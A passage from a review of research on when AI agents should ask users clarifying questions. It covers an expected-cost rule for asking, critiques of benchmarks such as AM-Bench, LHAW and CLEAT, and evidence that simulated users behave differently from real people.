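People differ enough to justify giving users some control over how often an assistant asks. In the Microsoft survey, the type of work, developers' attitudes to each task, and their experience and other traits together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Adding each developer's general tendency to allow more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. The length of time someone had used AI would therefore, alone, be a poor predictor of how much freedom they wanted to give an assistant.

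That supports letting people choose, but not through a single setting for every interruption. Someone who turns off approval for routine edits may still want to be asked about the goal. A fixed limit on questions wouldn't suit everyone either, because many people want to work more closely with an agent on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

A setting for clarifying questions could instead change the value of *c* in the expected-cost rule. Suppose one user finds a question as bothersome as 20 seconds of work, another finds it as bothersome as a minute of work, and each question would prevent 90% of wrong guesses.

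| Time to repair a wrong guess | Ask the first user if the chance of error is above | Ask the second user if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| 20 minutes | 1.9% | 5.6% |

If the assistant had a 30% chance of being wrong and the mistake would take two minutes to fix, it would ask only the first user. If the fix would take 20 minutes, it would ask both. The second user would avoid many minor questions but still get the ones that could prevent serious mistakes.

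Choosing a setting is harder for new users, who don't yet know how often the assistant guesses wrong. Claude Code starts with manual approval and lets people relax it. The gradual increase in automatic approval suggests that many do so as they learn what the agent can handle. An assistant could treat clarifying questions similarly, starting with a moderate default and letting users ask for fewer questions on a particular matter, such as formatting.

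An assistant could also learn from what users do, as the coding agent Hedwig does, though its developers tested it only with invented programmers. But behaviour can be hard to interpret. A quick approval might mean that the user trusts the agent or that they aren't paying attention. If a user interrupts to add a missing detail, the assistant might take this as annoyance and start asking less, when the user would have preferred to be asked about that detail at the start. Showing users what the assistant has learned and letting them correct it would reduce that risk.

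## What do benchmarks assume about the people who give the tasks?

Benchmarks for clarifying questions mostly assume that users know the missing detail, give it correctly when asked and don't mind the interruption. Developers run these sets of scored tasks thousands of times to compare models, so they usually have a language model play the user or include no user at all. The scores therefore provide a lot of information about agents but little evidence about whether these assumptions hold for people.

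Many benchmarks follow the rule that an agent should ask whenever needed information is missing (the ask-when-uncertain standard). This rule serves users well if five things are true.

1. The agent can recognise that information is missing.
2. The user knows the answer and will give it.
3. The answer improves the result.
4. The question costs the user little.
5. The user would rather answer a question than correct a wrong guess.

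The expected-cost rule reduces to the standard when asking places no burden on the user and answers are always right. The threshold for asking then falls to zero, so the agent should ask whenever an answer has any chance of preventing a wrong guess.

A benchmark's scoring and setup can build in assumptions about users without anyone stating them. If an agent loses no points for asking questions, the benchmark assumes that answering them takes the user no time or effort. If the simulated user always has the missing fact, the agent is never tested with someone who doesn't know it. And if the run ends when the agent delivers its work, a wrong guess counts as a failure even when a real user could have corrected it in seconds.

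### Credit for spotting a vague instruction

IN3 is a task set that gives agents credit for asking when an instruction is vague. It mainly scores how accurately an agent judges whether an instruction is underspecified. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test a method of the same name for training agents to ask better questions. Without special training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, judged 65.7% of instructions correctly. Trained with CLEAT, it scored 6.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method.

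This directly tests whether agents can recognise that something is missing, but not whether the answer would help. The same paper's results for an older method, CLAM, show that better recognition doesn't always lead to better performance on tasks. CLAM classifies a request as ambiguous or clear, and asks a question only if it is ambiguous. It raised the model's accuracy on IN3 to 71.7% and its score on a set of travel tasks from 26.7% to 46.2%. But on two other task sets, the model's scores fell from 18.0% to 10.6% and from 49.1% to 20.3%.

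CLEAT's training measures the value of a question instead of assuming that the answer will help. From the same point in a conversation, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being required to ask it. The question's value is the difference in average score between the two sets of runs. A second model learns to predict that value, and the trained agent asks the question only if the prediction is above zero.

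Huang, Zhang and colleagues also point out that an answer can make the result worse if the agent misuses it. Their calculation includes a penalty for interaction only where a benchmark sets one, so it ignores the user's time unless the benchmark's designers chose to count it.

### Estimating gains when nobody answers

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of each request ambiguous or removed them. They ran every version with five models and four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and tools. Agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate the effect of replies, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete request.

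| What was wrong with the request | Success | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gains are modest partly because agents seldom asked. Across the six kinds of faulty request, they asked in an average of 26.6% of runs with one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% with the others.

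Agents had particular trouble with restrictions that the request left out, such as a ban on opening certain files. They completed 77.5% of these tasks but obeyed the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing in the request suggests that one exists. It is debatable whether the agent is at fault for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, but the result is a problem for a standard that relies on agents noticing what they haven't been told.

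The method's advantage over a simulated user is that its estimates don't depend on how one particular model replies. But it assumes that a single question gets the user to supply all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known from the start. If people answered only 73% of questions correctly, as in one of the product searches described earlier, and the other answers made no difference, the largest gain would fall from 24.1 percentage points to about 17.6.

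Huang, Li and colleagues measure how much text the model processes, which is a cost to whoever pays for the model. Answers about a missing goal would increase this amount, because the agent would go on to do work it had otherwise left unfinished. The results don't include the time a person spends answering.

### Sorting gaps by what happens without an answer

Some benchmarks do assume that asking has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three for long tasks: questions interrupt the person, delay the work while the agent waits, and, if there are too many, make people lose confidence in the agent. The paper's ideal agent would weigh these drawbacks against the value of the answer, as in the expected-cost rule.

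The benchmarks also account for missing information that doesn't matter. A language model removes information from a complete task, and agents then attempt the shortened version several times. The results determine how the missing information is classified.

- The gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end differently.
- It is benign if the agents succeed every time and end in the same state.

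The researchers discard shortened requests that have become different but valid tasks. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has done nothing wrong. The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 have outcome-critical gaps, 94 have divergent gaps and 70 have benign gaps. The agents in the trials didn't need to ask about the benign gaps, which make up about a quarter of the set.

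Answers helped considerably in the harder cases. When requests were complete, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in one group in at least one of three attempts. When two pieces of information were missing, its success rate by the same measure fell to 38.7%. Access to a simulated user raised it by 41.9 percentage points, to about 81%. This supports the premise that answers improve results, but also shows that they don't always make up fully for missing information.

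Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than leaving a detail out entirely. When a task mentioned "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about what it meant, while deleting the reference could make the gap easier to notice. People often write "the file" because they know which one they mean, so agents may be worst at recognising a kind of gap that people naturally leave.

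The simulated user has both the original task and the missing text. It answers questions about the missing text and tells the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. The simulation leaves out users who forget which file they meant or get tired of replying.

In a blog post about the benchmark, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) compare how much agents gain per question. GPT-5.2 asked often and gained a lot overall, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained more from each question. The researchers also had the simulated user play roles ranging from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive, and agents asked more when the user was more available. This shows that agents can respond to a described burden, but not how much a question burdens a real executive. The paper leaves for later work a decision rule that combines the value of a question with its burden on the user.

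The three types of gap also describe the agents and the scoring more than the user. If agents always deliver a report as a PDF and the scoring program accepts PDFs, leaving out the format counts as benign, even if the user would have liked to choose it.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) make the choice between asking and answering depend on how the user weighs speed against care, so they don't assume that a question is an equally minor inconvenience for everyone. A developer would still have to find out how a particular user weighs the two.

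### Reports that answer a different question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* sorted research agents' responses by whether they asked about a gap, stated an assumption or showed no awareness of the gap. Showing no awareness was the most common. With the vaguest queries, GPT-5.4 showed no awareness in 55% to 74% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and asked in 13% to 18%. The other two agents, both built for research, asked in no more than 2%.

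Removing all the important details from the queries also lowered the quality of the reports by 26% to 65% across the three agents and three benchmarks. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so users would get well-sourced reports that didn't cover what they wanted.

Runs in which the agent stated an assumption usually lost more quality than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing a gap in the query. This doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful, because agents may notice gaps mainly in especially vague queries, which would produce worse reports anyway. More importantly, no user read the assumptions, so nobody could correct a wrong one.

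The scores also depend on there being one intended question. In one example, the original query was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the reference to the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A person who typed the shorter query might have been satisfied with that report. In another example, replacing the names of two chemicals with vaguer terms raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84.

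The researchers based their vague queries on real ones. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and rewrote their queries when the first report wasn't what they needed. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query added information, and in 37% of those cases it added missing terminology. Someone who learned the right term from the first report might not have been able to supply it if asked beforehand.

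The table compares the four benchmarks. None of them tests whether users would rather answer a question than correct a finished result.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Who answers the agent's questions | Other premises left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN3, as used in *CLEAT* | Whether the agent correctly judges that an instruction is vague | The judgement score needs no answer | The user knows the answer; the answer helps; the question costs little |
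| *AM-Bench* | Whether the agent finishes the task and obeys its restrictions | Nobody; the researchers estimate the effect of a full answer | The user knows the answer; the question costs little |
| *LHAW* | Success with and without answers, and the gain per question | A language model that has the missing text | Real users know the answer and will give it; how much a question costs them |
| *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* | How well a report meets the original request, and whether the agent noticed the gap | It doesn't test the effect of answers | The user knows the answer; the answer helps; the question costs little |

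### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had real people replace the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The 451 participants worked through 165 airline and shopping tasks with the same agent that the simulated customers used. The researchers then compared the participants with 31 language models playing the customer.

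The researchers combined six measures of similarity into a score out of 100. For customers' behaviour, each measure takes the human and simulated averages and divides twice the smaller one by their sum. Identical averages score 100, and if one average is three times the other, the score is 50. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models built to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most of the general-purpose models in the paper's main comparison.

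The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, rarely showed real uncertainty, and quietly changed approach after the agent made a mistake, while people were more likely to push back. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that this makes the benchmark too easy and inflates agents' success rates. The benchmark is also a weak test of clarifying questions, because agents have little need to ask them when customers volunteer complete information.

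But the human participants were playing customers from written instructions, not bringing needs of their own, so they too had the answers in front of them. The comparison shows how people pass on information they have, not what happens when they haven't decided what they want. The researchers did ask participants to rate the number of questions and the effort of answering them, and other benchmarks could collect the same ratings.

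*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the shopper moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar agents. Simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. The simulated shoppers were least representative of people who spoke African American or Indian English.

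Simulated users can also behave differently from people even when their conversations are about as long. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed tasks about as often as people and took about as many turns, but chose different products and used different strategies. They also reported less satisfaction and trust than people did, while language models that judged the conversations from outside overestimated satisfaction. A developer who uses a model to measure satisfaction could therefore get a result that is too low if the model plays the user and too high if it rates the conversation.

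### When does a real person stop answering?

Simulated users can still be useful for training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, researchers hid details from photo descriptions and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%.

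Seventy-six people then described photographs to both the trained and untrained assistants, which turned the descriptions into new images. People could answer up to 15 questions per photograph and stop whenever they liked. The trained assistant's questions improved the match between the generated image and the photograph about twice as much as the untrained assistant's did. This is good evidence that training an assistant with simulated users can help real users.

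The simulation was much less accurate about patience. To imitate an impatient user, the researchers set the chance of stopping by question *b*, out of a maximum of *B*, as

(*b* / *B*)^1.5

With a maximum of 15, this formula gives an average of about 9.5 answers and a 9% chance of stopping after three or fewer. The real participants gave an average of 3.9 answers and a median of three, even though they were paid and offered a bonus for good results. Some may have had little left to add, since their first descriptions were typically 74 words long.

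Participants' patience also depended on the assistant. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, while the simulated users' patience did not depend on question quality. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Similarly, many people in the product searches stopped once they had found the product. A fixed patience limit does not account for people stopping for these reasons.

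The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but its conversations involved more reading and writing, averaging 267 words compared with 195 for the untrained one. The rounds were still about a minute and a half shorter. A benchmark that counts only questions would miss the longer messages. Because participants could look at the photograph throughout, the study provides little evidence about people who don't yet know what they want.

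### Raters who see only the next reply

Developers often train assistants on outside raters' choices between possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this may discourage questions. A rater who sees only the assistant's next reply compares a complete answer with a question whose benefit hasn't appeared yet. The answer may look better even if it rests on a wrong assumption. For instance, a confident answer about American football looks complete, even though half the people asking about "football" might have meant soccer.

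They present this as speculation and didn't test it on human raters. Their remedy is to judge a reply after the next exchange. Each rater answers the assistant's question, sees its response and then decides whether it met their need. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which slightly penalizes asking.

Zhang and colleagues used a model to simulate raters for factual questions to which people had found several possible answers. The model played one user for each answer. They scored the final responses with F1, which rewards finding the expected answers and penalises wrong ones.

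| F1 score, out of 100 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks first, with no training on preferences | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, trained on judgements of one reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks first, trained on judgements after the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging after the next exchange gave the best scores with all three models. But the last two rows compare ways of choosing among clarifying questions. They suggest that judging a single reply is a poor way to identify useful questions, not that people prefer immediate answers.

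The simulated users also had an unrealistic advantage, because the model that played them had been given the answer to the question it was asking. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. With Llama 2, asking first raised the score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that people had labelled unambiguous, which is more than one would expect from clarifying what the user meant. Someone who asks who won a match usually can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

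Another version of the assistant could choose whether to ask. With Llama 2, it asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. When a separate model made that choice, its judgments matched people's labels of ambiguity more often (59.0% compared with 53.7%), but again this didn't lead to better answers, and the score was slightly lower at 23.9.

Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure so that real people could also carry it out. It would be more informative if those people asked their own questions and could correct a direct answer. The current method allows a second turn only after a clarifying question, so a user can't respond to a wrong guess with "no, I meant soccer" and get another answer.
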